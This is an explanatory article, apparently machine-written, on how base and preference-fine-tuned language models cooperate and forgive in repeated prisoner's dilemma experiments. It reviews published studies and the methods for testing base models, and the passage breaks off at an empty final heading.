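# How preference fine-tuning changes cooperation and forgiveness in language models compared with their base models

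## What are base models, preference fine-tuning and forgiveness in a repeated game?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Developers turn the network into a chat assistant through several stages of training, and some publish the version from each stage. Researchers can therefore have an early and a late version play the same game, make a partner act selfishly, and record whether each version goes back to cooperating. They often choose the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which economists and biologists have long used as a simple model of cooperation between parties whose interests partly conflict.

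### The training stages

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The network predicts each next token in passages from web pages, books and computer code, and training adjusts its parameters to make the token that actually followed more probable. The text is the only training signal, and nobody grades passages for being true, helpful or kind. The resulting base model continues whatever text it is given. It will continue a recipe from its opening, but it may follow a question with either an answer or more questions, because its training text also includes lists of questions.

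Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the next-token objective but trains the model on example conversations written by people or other models. The model learns to reproduce the assistant's side of these conversations, which demonstrates the wanted behaviour. After SFT, the model already answers questions like an assistant.

Preference fine-tuning trains a model on judgments, made by people or a model standing in for them, of which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these judgments to train a separate reward model. The reward model then scores answers generated by the chat model, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the SFT model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains on each pair directly, raising the probability of the preferred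 answer relative to the rejected one.

Many recent models then go through further reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. For example, the program can check whether a mathematical answer matches the known solution or whether code passes its tests. At this stage, people's preferences affect the training signal only through the choice of tasks.

*COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) covers seven lineages of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. One lineage runs from the base model Llama-3.1 8B to Tülu-3-SFT and then Tülu-3-DPO. The final checkpoint comes from DPO in some lineages and from RLHF in others, while the mathematical model DeepSeekMath ends with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that scores several answers to the same prompt against each other. The Nemotron-Cascade lineage adds a stage of reinforcement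 learning on following instructions after RLHF. Chat models therefore differ in the training stages they have gone through. A difference between a base model and a chat model is not by itself evidence about preference fine-tuning, because the chat model has also gone through SFT and may have gone through other stages afterward.

These stages do not usually train a model on repeated games. Raters compare answers and test programs check solutions, without a partner who remembers the last round or a score that builds up over many rounds. Pretraining text includes a good deal about such games, such as textbook chapters and stories of betrayal and reconciliation, but the model only learns to predict this text and is not rewarded for playing well. Its response to a partner's defection is therefore usually a by-product of training for something else.

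### The prisoner's dilemma and the effect of repetition

In the prisoner's dilemma two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or to defect. The political scientist Robert Axelrod used the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 in his work on the game in the 1980s, and they remain common:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | Player 3, partner 3 | Player 0, partner 5 |
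| Player defects | Player 5, partner 0 | Player 1, partner 1 |

A player scores more by defecting whether the partner cooperates (5 points rather than 3) or defects (1 rather than 0). If both players reason this way, each gets 1 point, although each could have had 3 if both had cooperated. Taking turns exploiting each other also scores less than mutual cooperation, because alternating between 5 and 0 averages 2.5 points a round.

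When the game repeats, a player who defects now may lose the partner's cooperation later. Suppose each round is followed by another with probability p, and the partner cooperates until the first defection and never again afterwards. A player who always cooperates can expect 3/(1 − p) points in total. A player who defects from the start gets 5 points in the first round and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + p/(1 − p). The two totals are equal when p is 1/2, and cooperation earns more when p is higher. With a 90% chance of another round, the cooperator can expect 30 points and the defector 14.

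The result depends on the players not knowing which round is the last. If they do know, defection is the best choice in that round, whatever happened before. Defecting in the second-to-last round then can't affect later cooperation, so it is the best choice there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry describes this backward induction, but adds that people in long games of known length behave much as they do in games of uncertain length, except in the last few rounds. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) used games of ten rounds and acknowledged that constant defection is rational when the number of rounds is known. Liu and colleagues recorded 200 rounds but told their models only that another round would follow with 99% probability. Backward induction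 therefore justifies refusing to cooperate in the first study but not in the second.

Repetition does not guarantee cooperation. Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, meaning neither can gain by changing strategy alone. Many outcomes are possible in theory, so experiments are needed to find out how people or models actually play.

### Strategies

A strategy in a repeated game is a rule that gives a move for every possible history. Five of them recur throughout the literature.

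| Strategy | Rule | Reply to a first defection | If the partner then cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Cooperate in every round | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Always defect | Defect in every round | Defects | Defects |
| Grim trigger | Cooperate until a defection occurs, then defect for good | Defects | Defects |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperate first, then copy the partner's last move | Defects | Cooperates |
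| Generous tit-for-tat | As tit-for-tat, but let some defections pass at random | Cooperates with a fixed probability, otherwise defects | Cooperates |

Axelrod made tit-for-tat famous with a tournament in which computer programs submitted by game theorists all played each other. Tit-for-tat won, and it won again in a second tournament, whose 63 entrants had all seen the results of the first. Axelrod thought it succeeded because it was nice (never the first to defect), retaliatory, forgiving and clear. In *The evolution of cooperation* (1981), he and the biologist William Hamilton argued that reciprocity can get started in an asocial population and, once established, resist invasion by other strategies.

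Tit-for-tat has done less well in later work. It came fourteenth out of fifty in the mid-2000s tournament that most closely repeated Axelrod's set-up, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A strategy's score depends on its opponents, and no strategy is best against every set of opponents. How forgiving a model is therefore isn't enough to judge whether it plays well or badly.

### One accidental defection

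The main weakness of tit-for-tat shows up once moves can go wrong. Let two players, Ann and Ben, both follow it, and let Ann defect by accident in round 1 while Ben cooperates. In round 2 Ben copies the defection and Ann copies Ben's earlier cooperation. In round 3 they change places:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Defects (accident) | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | Defects |
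| Ben | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates |

This continues forever unless another accident happens, and each player averages 2.5 points instead of 3. If accidents keep happening, even rarely, the long-run average falls to 2.25, which is what two players would earn by choosing every move with a coin toss.

If Ann and Ben both play generous tit-for-tat, each forgives a defection with probability 1/3. In round 2 Ann cooperates, and Ben has a 1/3 chance of cooperating too, which would restore mutual cooperation. If he defects, Ann faces a defection in round 3 and forgives it with the same probability. Each round therefore has a 1/3 chance of restoring mutual cooperation, and the average wait is 1 ÷ 1/3, or three rounds, counting the round in which both cooperate again. In about 13% of cases, they still haven't returned to mutual cooperation after five rounds.

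The limit on forgiveness is 1/3 because forgiving more often would make occasional defection profitable. A player who deliberately defects once against a cooperative partner gains 2 points in that round (5 instead of 3). When the player returns to cooperation in the next round, the partner either forgives or retaliates, and retaliation leaves the player with 0 instead of 3. If the partner forgives with probability q, the expected loss is 3(1 − q), which equals the gain when q is 1/3. Permanent defection pays only when q is above 1/2, so the lower limit of 1/3 applies. The general formula, which the Stanford entry credits to Molander, also gives 1/3 for these payoffs (the entry prints 25%, which does not follow from its formula).

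Forgiveness therefore has a downside, and the right amount depends on how often moves go wrong. If moves never go wrong, there is little to repair. If nearly half of all moves are accidentally reversed, a player can learn almost nothing from a partner's past moves, and always defecting is the best reply.

### Leniency, forgiveness and unconditional cooperation

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, distinguish leniency from forgiveness, both of which count as forgiving in everyday speech. Leniency means not retaliating at the first defection, and forgiveness means trying cooperation again after having punished. Tit-for-tat is forgiving but not lenient, since it retaliates immediately but cooperates again once the partner does. A grim strategy that waits for two consecutive rounds with a defection and then defects forever is lenient but not forgiving. Tit-for-two-tats,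 which defects only after the partner defects twice in a row, is both. Generous tit-for-tat is lenient when it randomly cooperates after a defection, and otherwise forgives as tit-for-tat does.

Fudenberg and colleagues count "always cooperate" as both lenient and forgiving when they add up strategies, and it looks like an extreme case of both. But a lenient or forgiving player will withhold cooperation from a partner who keeps defecting, while an unconditional cooperator does not respond to its partner's behaviour at all and can be exploited without limit. This difference is easy to miss in data on language models, because researchers usually measure forgiveness as the chance of cooperating given a past defection, and a model that always cooperates would get a perfect score.

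Researchers use "forgiving" in different senses. Axelrod called tit-for-tat forgiving because it returns to cooperation once the partner does. *Emergence and suppression of cooperation by action visibility in transparent games* describes it as the "non-forgiving" version of generous tit-for-tat, because it always defects on the move straight after a partner's defection.

Fudenberg and colleagues also provide a human yardstick. They had 384 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money in a laboratory at Harvard, with a 7/8 chance of another round each time. In the main treatments the computer reversed each intended move with probability 1/8, and in two control treatments with probability 1/16 or not at all. Players learned when their own move had flipped, but saw only the partner's actual move and could not tell an accident from malice. Cooperating meant paying a cost to give the partner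 a larger benefit, and the ratio of benefit to cost ranged from 1.5 to 4. At a ratio of 4, the last four games of each session gave these figures:

| Chance that a move flips | Cooperation overall | Leniency | Forgiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| 1/16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 1/8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

Leniency here is the share of cases in which a player kept cooperating immediately after the partner's first defection in a game that had been cooperative until then. Forgiveness is measured among players who had started by cooperating, had suffered a defection and had themselves defected in the previous round. It is the share of cases in which these players returned to cooperation. This second measure mostly excludes people who never retaliate, so it captures forgiveness more cleanly than the measure commonly used in work on language models.

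People were thus much slower to retaliate, and quicker to forgive, when a defection might have been an accident. Many wrote afterwards that they had given their partner the benefit of the doubt. When the chance of a move being flipped rose from 1/16 to 1/8, forgiveness fell, but not by a statistically significant amount. At 1/8, forgiveness was 18% when the benefit of cooperation was twice the cost, and about a third when it was two and a half or four times the cost.

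Patience was also profitable at the highest ratio. Tit-for-two-tats had the highest expected earnings of the strategies people used, 29.7 points against 21.0 for always defecting, yet an estimated 23% of players always defected. Kindness does not seem to explain who forgave. Participants also divided money with a stranger who had no say, and the amount they gave did not consistently predict their leniency or forgiveness. Fudenberg and colleagues conclude that leniency and forgiveness were mainly strategic.

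The games lasted only about eight rounds on average, too short to tell a player who forgives slowly from one who never does. In FORRT's atlas of replication attempts, the page for *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* lists one replication, by Camerer and colleagues in 2016, and classifies it as successful.

### Two explanations for forgiveness in a chat model

If a chat model returns to cooperation after the other player defects, there are two competing explanations. The model may have learned forgiveness during pretraining, from what people write about quarrels, apologies and second chances. Or assistant training may have instilled it, because the people who write example answers and the raters who compare answers tend to favour a patient, agreeable tone.

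The first account predicts that a base model will already forgive, if it can be made to play the game. The second predicts that forgiveness will be weak in the base model and appear at some later checkpoint. Assistant training might also make a model more cooperative whatever its partner does. An experimenter who looked only at the move after a defection could easily mistake that for forgiveness.

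## What do chat models do after a partner defects?

In published experiments, chat models differed in how readily they forgave a partner's defection. In one experiment, GPT-4 never cooperated again after its partner defected once. In another, Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, cooperated in 63% of the rounds right after a partner exploited it. The models tested date from 2022 to 2025, and their developers have since replaced most of them, so the results may not hold for current assistants.

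### After a single defection

Akata and colleagues used a program that defects in round 1 and cooperates in the next nine, so a model that goes back to cooperating is not defected against again. Each player gets 8 points if both cooperate and 5 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. The 2025 version of the study covers three models released in 2023 (GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B) and two older OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. Each model also played a program that always cooperates and one that always defects. The table gives the share of the ten rounds in which each model defected.

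| Model | Partner always cooperates | Partner defects once | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude 2 | 90% | 80% | 80% |
| text-davinci-003 | 90% | 10% | 40% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| text-davinci-002 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The middle column is misleading without the other two. GPT-4 always cooperated with a partner who never defected and defected permanently after one bad round, as grim trigger does. Claude 2 defected almost as much after the bad round, but it defected even more against the partner who never defected, so its defections were not retaliation. Llama 2 and text-davinci-002 cooperated in every round with every partner, including the constant defector. Only text-davinci-003 retaliated once and then returned to cooperation, but it also defected against the constant cooperator in nine rounds out of ten.

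Refusing to forgive raised GPT-4's score here because the partner never retaliated. GPT-4 scored 90 points against the one-time defector, and Llama 2 scored 72. The partner scored 10 points against GPT-4 and 82 against Llama 2, so the two players' combined score was 54 points lower with GPT-4.

Backward induction doesn't explain GPT-4's pattern of play as a whole. The models knew how long the game would last, and a player who reasons backwards from the last round concludes that defection is rational and defects from the start against everybody. GPT-4 cooperated for all ten rounds with the constant cooperator. In further runs, its play did not change in the last round, nor when Akata and colleagues varied the probability of another round.

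The result held when Akata and colleagues reordered and renamed the options, used dollars or coins instead of points, added cover stories and lengthened the game. Mutual cooperation stayed at or below 10% in all but two combinations of option names and units, both of which used coins.

Telling GPT-4 more about its partner made it either less cooperative or more forgiving, depending on what it was told. When told that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate, GPT-4 defected in every round, including the first. When told that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, it went back to cooperating. In the 2023 preprint, Akata and colleagues place this return in round 3, so GPT-4 retaliated for one round and then forgave. People in the Harvard experiments of Fudenberg and colleagues also forgave more often when moves could go wrong. In GPT-4's case, the partner's moves were the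 same as before, so adding one sentence to a bare description of the game was enough to reverse its unforgiving play.

Akata and colleagues also had 195 people play GPT-4 for ten rounds. Asking GPT-4 to predict the person's move before choosing its own slightly raised mutual cooperation, without a detectable effect on people's scores. (They call GPT-4 without this extra step the "base version", which is still a chat model and not a base model. Other researchers have reused the human data, which come up again under the question of pretraining text.)

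Results for GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, are broadly similar. In *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, Phelps and Russell (2024) had it play six rounds with each of four partners, with the length announced in advance. One partner always defected, one always cooperated, and two played tit-for-tat, one opening with cooperation and the other with defection. The tit-for-tat partner that opened with defection resembles Akata's one-time defector, since it cooperates in round 2 if the model cooperated in round 1.

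Under neutral instructions, the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 cooperated about 69% of the time with the tit-for-tat partner who opened with cooperation, about 41% with the tit-for-tat partner who opened with defection, and about 38% with the constant defector. (These percentages are probabilities converted from the odds in Phelps and Russell's statistical model.) GPT-3.5 hardly distinguished between the last two partners, whereas a true tit-for-tat player would cooperate in three rounds of six with the partner who opened with defection, as the two take turns retaliating, and in only one round of six with the constant defector. Phelps and Russell found no statistically significant difference in cooperation between these two partners for any of their five kinds of instruction in any of three model versions.

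They had expected more cooperation with the tit-for-tat partner, at least under cooperative instructions, and interpret the result as unexpected forgiveness towards constant defectors. The results are also consistent with a less favourable interpretation, that an opening defection reduced cooperation nearly as much as six defections in a row. Totals over six rounds are not enough to distinguish the two interpretations because they do not show in which rounds the models cooperated.

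### Instructions and model versions

Phelps and Russell mainly wanted to know whether GPT-3.5 could act out a described character. They began each game by giving the model a role, such as a "selfless philanthropist" or a "ruthless equities trader", and wrote three versions of each kind of role. In the neutral group, they told the model only that it was a participant in a psychology experiment or a helpful assistant, or gave it no role.

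| Kind of role | Average cooperation |
|---|---|
| Altruistic | 67% |
| Cooperative | 62% |
| Neutral | 56% |
| Selfish | 41% |
| Competitive | 34% |

These averages cover all four partners and all three model versions. The neutral group played much like the cooperative one but responded slightly less to the partner's behaviour. Phelps and Russell suggest that conditional reciprocity may be the default in GPT models for tasks like this one. That fits the rise in cooperation when the partner opened by cooperating, but the comparison between the two tit-for-tat partners shows that the default was not tit-for-tat.

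The three versions of GPT-3.5 date from March, June and November 2023. In the neutral group they behaved similarly, and their odds of cooperating with a constant defector were 27% to 32% of their odds of cooperating with the friendlier tit-for-tat partner. They differed when given a role to play. With altruistic roles, the March and June versions cooperated clearly less with partners who defected, but the November version cooperated at least 75% of the time with every partner. With selfish roles, the earlier versions still adjusted to the partner, while the November version showed no significant adjustment. In both cases the November version followed its role more literally and responded less to its partner's moves. The neutral group showed no large increase in forgiveness during 2023, although the altruistic role alone would have suggested one.

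### When defections keep coming

A model can learn little about its partner from a single defection in a short game, so Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, used games of 100 rounds and repeated each game 100 times. They tested the 70-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, as well as GPT-3.5. The partners chose at random, cooperating with a fixed probability that ranged from 0 to 1 across games. To check that the models understood the game, Fontana and colleagues asked them about the rules, past moves and current scores. Most answers were between 80% and 100% accurate.

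Each player gets separate scores for niceness, retaliation and forgiveness. The retaliation score is the share of the partner's unprovoked defections that the player answers with an immediate defection. The forgiveness score rises when the player cooperates again after a defection and falls when the player keeps defecting after the partner has gone back to cooperating.

All three models were usually nice, GPT-3.5 least so. After that they went different ways:

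- Llama 2 almost never cooperated with partners who cooperated up to 40% of the time. Its cooperation rose steeply once partners cooperated in 60% to 70% of rounds, and with friendlier partners its play came closest to always cooperating. It was then forgiving and seldom retaliated.
- GPT-3.5 changed more gradually. It still cooperated in 20% to 40% of rounds with mostly hostile partners and did not reach full cooperation even with a partner who never defected.
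- Llama 3 cooperated in under 30% of rounds with any partner who ever defected, and in nearly all rounds with one who never did. It was rarely forgiving, and grim trigger fitted its play best at every level of hostility.

Llama 3's low figure follows almost directly from grim trigger. A partner who cooperates 90% of the time will first defect in round 10 on average, and a player who never forgives will then defect in the remaining 90 rounds or so. Llama 3 can therefore defect in most rounds while still being "nice" in the technical sense of never defecting first.

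No model was nice, forgiving and retaliatory at the same time under any condition. Axelrod attributed tit-for-tat's success to that combination. When a model forgave, it had also mostly stopped retaliating, so its forgiveness is hard to distinguish from unconditional cooperation.

Forgiveness is also pointless as a strategy against random partners, because neither cooperation nor retaliation affects their next move. With Axelrod's payoffs, defecting against a partner who cooperates 80% of the time earns 4.2 points a round on average, and cooperating earns 2.4. Llama 3's defections were therefore close to the best available reply, while Llama 2 lost points by tolerating defection. A model that forgives such a partner may be generous or may have misjudged whom it is playing, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. The title's comparison with people has a similar weakness,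 because Fontana and colleagues took their human figures from earlier experiments in which people generally played other people.

In a further test, Fontana and colleagues had Llama 2 play a partner who defected in every round. When the prompt contained the whole history, Llama 2 switched to defection within the first 5 to 10 rounds, then gradually returned to cooperation, cooperating fully after round 50. When the prompt contained only the last ten rounds, it kept defecting to the end. With only the full-history result, the return to cooperation would have looked like forgiveness. Fontana and colleagues suggest it came from a preference for positive options combined with difficulty using long prompts, and they limited the history to ten rounds in their main experiments. The history limit did not change the behavior of Llama 3 or GPT-3.5.

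### Forgiveness against different partners

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, entered models in seven tournaments based on Axelrod's. They used his payoffs and told each model the probability that the match would end after any round. Most tournaments started with 24 players: two copies of each of ten hand-written strategies, two of an OpenAI model and two of a Google model. Strategies that scored well gained copies in the next phase at the expense of those that scored badly. Before every move, the model saw up to 20 rounds of the match's history and wrote a short explanation of its choice.

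The figures below are how often each model cooperated in the round after it had cooperated and its partner had defected. They come from games with a 10% chance of ending after each round.

| Model | Mostly hand-written strategies | The same, with a random player added in each phase | Mostly other language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | not entered | not entered | 63% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16% | 23% | 47% |
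| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3% | 11% | 9% |

The last column comes from a tournament that started with four copies each of the three models, a player that chose at random, and a program that inferred its partner's strategy from past moves. The models clearly differed in how they responded to defection, even with the same prompts and rules. This difference doesn't show in the overall cooperation rate, which was 96% for both Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini and 93% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Partners rarely defected, so the models' responses to defection had little effect on that rate.

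GPT-4o-mini forgave three times as often in the tournament where it played mostly other language models, although its instructions and the chance of another round were the same in both. Payne and Alloui-Cros think the models recognised opponents capable of reciprocity and adjusted to them. Another possibility is that the defections followed different histories. A defection by a hostile program may be the latest of several, whereas one by a generally cooperative model may well interrupt a long run of cooperation. The published rate pools these cases, so a different mix of them could change the rate even if the model responded to each kind of history in the same way in both tournaments.

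In the terms of Fudenberg and colleagues, this rate mostly measures leniency, since the model has not yet retaliated when it chooses. The rate of cooperation after both players have defected is closer to what they call forgiveness. It was 40% for Claude 3 Haiku, 16% for GPT-4o-mini and 15% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. After defecting against a cooperating partner, Claude 3 Haiku returned to cooperation 65% of the time, compared with 32% and 16% for the others. It therefore ranked first whichever of the three measures is used to define forgiveness. GPT-4o-mini was much more lenient than Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only slightly more likely to cooperate after mutual defection.

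Being lenient 63% of the time is risky because a partner gains by defecting occasionally once leniency exceeds one-third. Claude 3 Haiku nonetheless grew from four copies to five in its tournament. GPT-4o-mini fell to three, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and the program that inferred strategies rose to six each. Few players there tried to exploit others, and nobody tested Claude 3 Haiku among the hand-written strategies.

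In one tournament, each match had a 75% chance of ending after every round, so players had little to gain from future cooperation. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 2% of its moves and multiplied, whereas GPT-4o-mini cooperated in 96% and died out. The tournament provides little evidence about forgiveness, because most matches ended before GPT-4o-mini could respond to being exploited. Its 17% rate of cooperating after exploitation appears to come from a single return to cooperation in six cases. Payne and Alloui-Cros also ran each tournament only once, so there is no estimate of how much even the better-supported figures would vary between runs.

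*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) tested models against a wider field of 240 established strategies. The models performed as well as the best of these strategies, sometimes better, and the paper describes them as nice, provocable and generous. "Provocable" means that they retaliate, which differs from the finding of Fontana and colleagues, whose models never combined niceness, retaliation and forgiveness. The partners may explain the difference, since most classical strategies respond to how they are treated, unlike random partners. The paper's summaries conflict on how well the models adapt when a partner changes strategy mid-game. The abstract on Microsoft's website says that they match or surpass people, but the introduction says that they adapt worse. The study is better evidence that language models can do well in a tournament than that they adjust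 to a change in the partner.

### Why GPT-4 and Claude 3 Haiku look so different

In these studies, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Haiku played games that differ in almost everything that could affect forgiveness.

| | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Study | Akata and colleagues | Payne and Alloui-Cros |
| Partner | A program that defects only in round 1 | Mostly other language models |
| Length | Ten rounds, announced in advance | 10% chance of ending after each round |
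| Loss if the partner defects again | 5 points | 1 point |
| Gain per round if cooperation returns | 3 points | 2 points |
| Form of the answer | The choice alone | An explanation, then the choice |
| Measure | Any return to cooperation in the game | Cooperation in the very next round |
| Result | None | 63% |

The payoffs alone could matter a good deal. A player who offers cooperation to a partner who then defects again gets 0 points, whereas mutual defection would have given it 5 in Akata's game, which GPT-4 played, and 1 in the game of Payne and Alloui-Cros. A failed offer therefore loses five times as many points in Akata's game, while a successful one gains only 1.5 times as many. A player weighing these amounts would be more cautious in Akata's game, however forgiving it was in general. GPT-4 did not adjust its play for the last round, which is some reason to doubt that it weighed the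 payoffs, but no one has checked by running both models in both games.

Within single studies, changing the setting affected a model's behaviour about as much as changing the model did. With one added sentence about mistakes, GPT-4 went from never forgiving to forgiving after one round of retaliation. GPT-4o-mini went from 16% to 47% with a new set of partners, a wider gap than the one between it and Claude 3 Haiku in the same tournament. It therefore makes little sense to describe a model's level of forgiveness without naming the game and the partner. Comparisons between models are sounder when one study gives them the same partners and prompt, as with Llama 2 and Llama 3 or the three models in the last tournament. The problem remains with newer models. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports differences between providers and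 generations that bear on whether forgiveness holds from one version to the next, but it again uses prisoner's dilemmas with an announced length of ten rounds.

### What these studies leave open about training

None of the studies compared a chat model with its own base model, and the models they did compare differ in both pretraining text and assistant training. The developer changed both between Llama 2 and Llama 3, and either change could have turned a forgiving player into an unforgiving one. Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash come from three companies and also differ in both. Payne and Alloui-Cros chose their models partly to see whether different training data "and/or" fine-tuning methods lead to different styles of play. They found different styles, but their design cannot show which caused them.

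The researchers' explanations are therefore guesses, and they attribute some behavior to fine-tuning and some to pretraining. Phelps and Russell say RLHF gave the November version of GPT-3.5 its better grasp of altruism. But all three versions they tested were chat models, and OpenAI may have changed other things between releases, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of RLHF. They also say their role prompts worked because of what GPT had learned in pretraining. Akata and colleagues link GPT-4's failure to plan for the last round to its training on next-token prediction, and find its selfish play surprising in a model trained to be a benevolent assistant.

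GPT-4 shows that assistant training doesn't always produce a model that forgives. But its results don't show whether training made it more or less forgiving, because its base model might have forgiven even less readily or more often. The same is true of Claude 3 Haiku's 63%, since its base model could have scored 30% or 90% in the same tournament.

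## How can a base model be tested in the same game as a chat model?

To compare a chat model with its base model, an experimenter needs moves from both, but a base model only continues text. If a prompt gives the rules of the prisoner's dilemma and ends with "Do you cooperate or defect?", a chat model will usually choose, while the base model may continue with a paragraph of game theory or the next exercise on a worksheet. Dropping the unusable replies would not solve the problem, because the comparison would then rest on the occasions when the base model happened to continue with a move.

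Some researchers read the probabilities the model assigns to the possible moves, and others have the model write a short rationale and then pick a label.

### Reading the probabilities of the decision words

An experimenter can write the prompt so that the natural next token is a move, and then read the model's next-token probabilities without having it write anything. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, did this with 120 pairs of open-weight base and chat models. They were studying how well models predict human decisions, but the same steps work for a model that plays:

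1. The prompt gives the rules, the player's role and the history of the game so far.
2. It ends with an unfinished piece of JSON, a common format for structured data, such as `{"decision": "`. In ordinary text a value almost always follows an opening like this.
3. The model processes the prompt once, and the experimenter records the probabilities of the decision words, here "cooperate" and "defect".
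4. The experimenter divides the probability of "cooperate" by the sum of the two.

Suppose a model assigns 54% probability to "cooperate", 36% to "defect" and 10% to everything else. Its cooperation rate is 54/90, or 60%. A model that assigns 3% to "cooperate" and 2% to "defect" also gets 60%, even though 95% of its probability is on continuations that are not moves. The experimenter therefore has to check the total probability of the two moves as well as their ratio.

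Base models can supply a move, but mostly when the format of the prompt requires one. When Shapira and colleagues replaced the JSON ending with a looser one such as "Answer:", the base models' total probability on the decision words fell from about 90% to under 10%.

To play a whole game this way, the experimenter picks the model's move at random according to the calculated probability, adds both players' moves to the history and repeats the procedure. The model never writes any reasoning, so the method measures its immediate leaning.

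In a base model, that leaning reflects whatever player the text seems to describe. A record of points and moves could come from a laboratory experiment, a textbook or the log of a computer tournament, and the players in these texts behave differently. Shapira and colleagues distinguish playing a game from predicting how someone else plays it. The two are hard to separate in a base model because it chooses a move by predicting how a document continues.

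### Sampling a rationale and then a label

In the main experiments by Liu and colleagues, base and chat models follow the same procedure. In each round, the model sees the rules and the recent history, writes a rationale, and then selects the label of a legal action. Writing a rationale first is closer to how people use language models, and it lets the model work through the payoffs before it chooses. But a base model's rationale may drift off topic, or it may argue for one action before the model selects the label for the other.

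The sampling settings can also exaggerate a weak preference. Liu and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely tokens even more likely, and a top-p of 0.8, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach 80%. If a model gives one of two labels a probability of 75%, and temperature is applied before top-p, as is usual, the temperature raises that probability to about 83%. The label now exceeds 80% by itself, so top-p removes the other one and the model picks the same label every time. A moderate preference for cooperation can therefore appear as 100% cooperation, unless different rationales lead the model to prefer different labels, whereas reading the probabilities directly would have given 75%.

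Invalid answers correspond to low probability on the decision words. If a model gives a valid label in only four of ten attempts, and the experimenter retries until it does, the data over-represent the rationales that happened to lead to a valid answer. Reporting the share of invalid answers would let readers judge how serious this bias is, but Liu and colleagues do not report it.

### Controls for the prompt

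Chat models normally receive text in a chat template, a set of markers that show where the instructions, the user's message and the assistant's reply begin. Base models normally receive plain text. If each model gets its usual format, a difference in play could come from the training or from the markers. Shapira and colleagues tested all four combinations:

| | Plain prompt | Chat template |
|---|---|---|
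| Base model | Usual format | Control |
| Chat model | Control | Usual format |

Comparing the models within one column holds the format constant. With each model in its usual format, base models predicted people's decisions better in 9.7 comparisons for every one that chat models won. The ratio was 5.0 to 1 when both got the plain prompt and 5.3 to 1 when both got the template. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the advantage lies in the model's parameters and not in the format. The direction supports them, but the ratio nearly halved, so the format probably contributed something too. (The set of usable pairs can also change with the format, which makes the ratios only roughly comparable.)

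The test also needs to control for the order and names of the options. A model may pick an option more often because it comes first, is labelled A, or has a name with pleasant associations, such as "cooperate". If a model picks the first option 90% of the time whatever it stands for, it will cooperate 90% of the time when cooperation comes first and 10% when it comes second. Averaging the two orders gives 50%, which correctly indicates no preference for either action. Akata and colleagues reordered and renamed the options for GPT-4, but Liu and colleagues describe no such check for their base models.

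Reordering can also affect whether a model gives a usable answer. When Shapira and colleagues reversed the order in which the instructions for the bargaining and negotiation games mention accepting and rejecting, the number of usable comparisons fell from 106 to 62. Base models still won most of them.

Shapira and colleagues excluded a pair from a game if either model put less than 80% of its probability on the decision words, on average. This rule removed only one of the 120 pairs from the repeated two-player games, which include the prisoner's dilemma, but it removed 68 from a game where people decided whether to buy a product from a seller. The chat model was often the one that failed. Google's Gemma 2 9B put 70% on the decision words as a base model and 1% as a chat model. Sometimes the base model failed instead. In the bargaining game, the original OLMo 7B put almost nothing on the decision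 words as a base model and 96% as a chat model. Excluding pairs makes the remaining figures more trustworthy, but limits them to models that met the threshold.

Comprehension questions, like those Fontana and colleagues asked, can show whether a model has followed the game. Llama 2 did badly on questions about running totals until the prompt stated the totals. An experimenter could give a base model the same questions as sentences to complete. If it answered them wrongly, that would be a good reason not to interpret its moves as forgiveness. Even a model that answered correctly might not use the information to choose its moves.

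### How untouched is a base model?

A recent base model may have been trained on many chat conversations. People have posted exchanges with chatbots on the web since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and pretraining text collected since then can include them. Developers may also add questions with model answers towards the end of pretraining. Shapira and colleagues assume that their base models had no training on the chat template. Even if those models were never trained on the template's markers, they could have learned from such text how assistants typically reply.

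If a recent base model forgives, it may have learned to do so from people's stories of reconciliation or from earlier assistants' patient replies in its pretraining text. Those replies would also make the base model more like a chat model before any fine-tuning, so the comparison could understate the effect of assistant training. Base models whose pretraining text predates ChatGPT would avoid most of this problem, but they are older and usually weaker.

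The right base checkpoint can be unclear. InternLM2 has two candidates, and Liu and colleagues used the one its developers name as the starting point for SFT, because the other had gone through additional pretraining. For SmolLM2, they tested the published base model, but the SFT model's documentation lists a different parent. Part of the difference between the published base model and the SFT model may therefore come from something other than SFT.

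### Four probabilities instead of one

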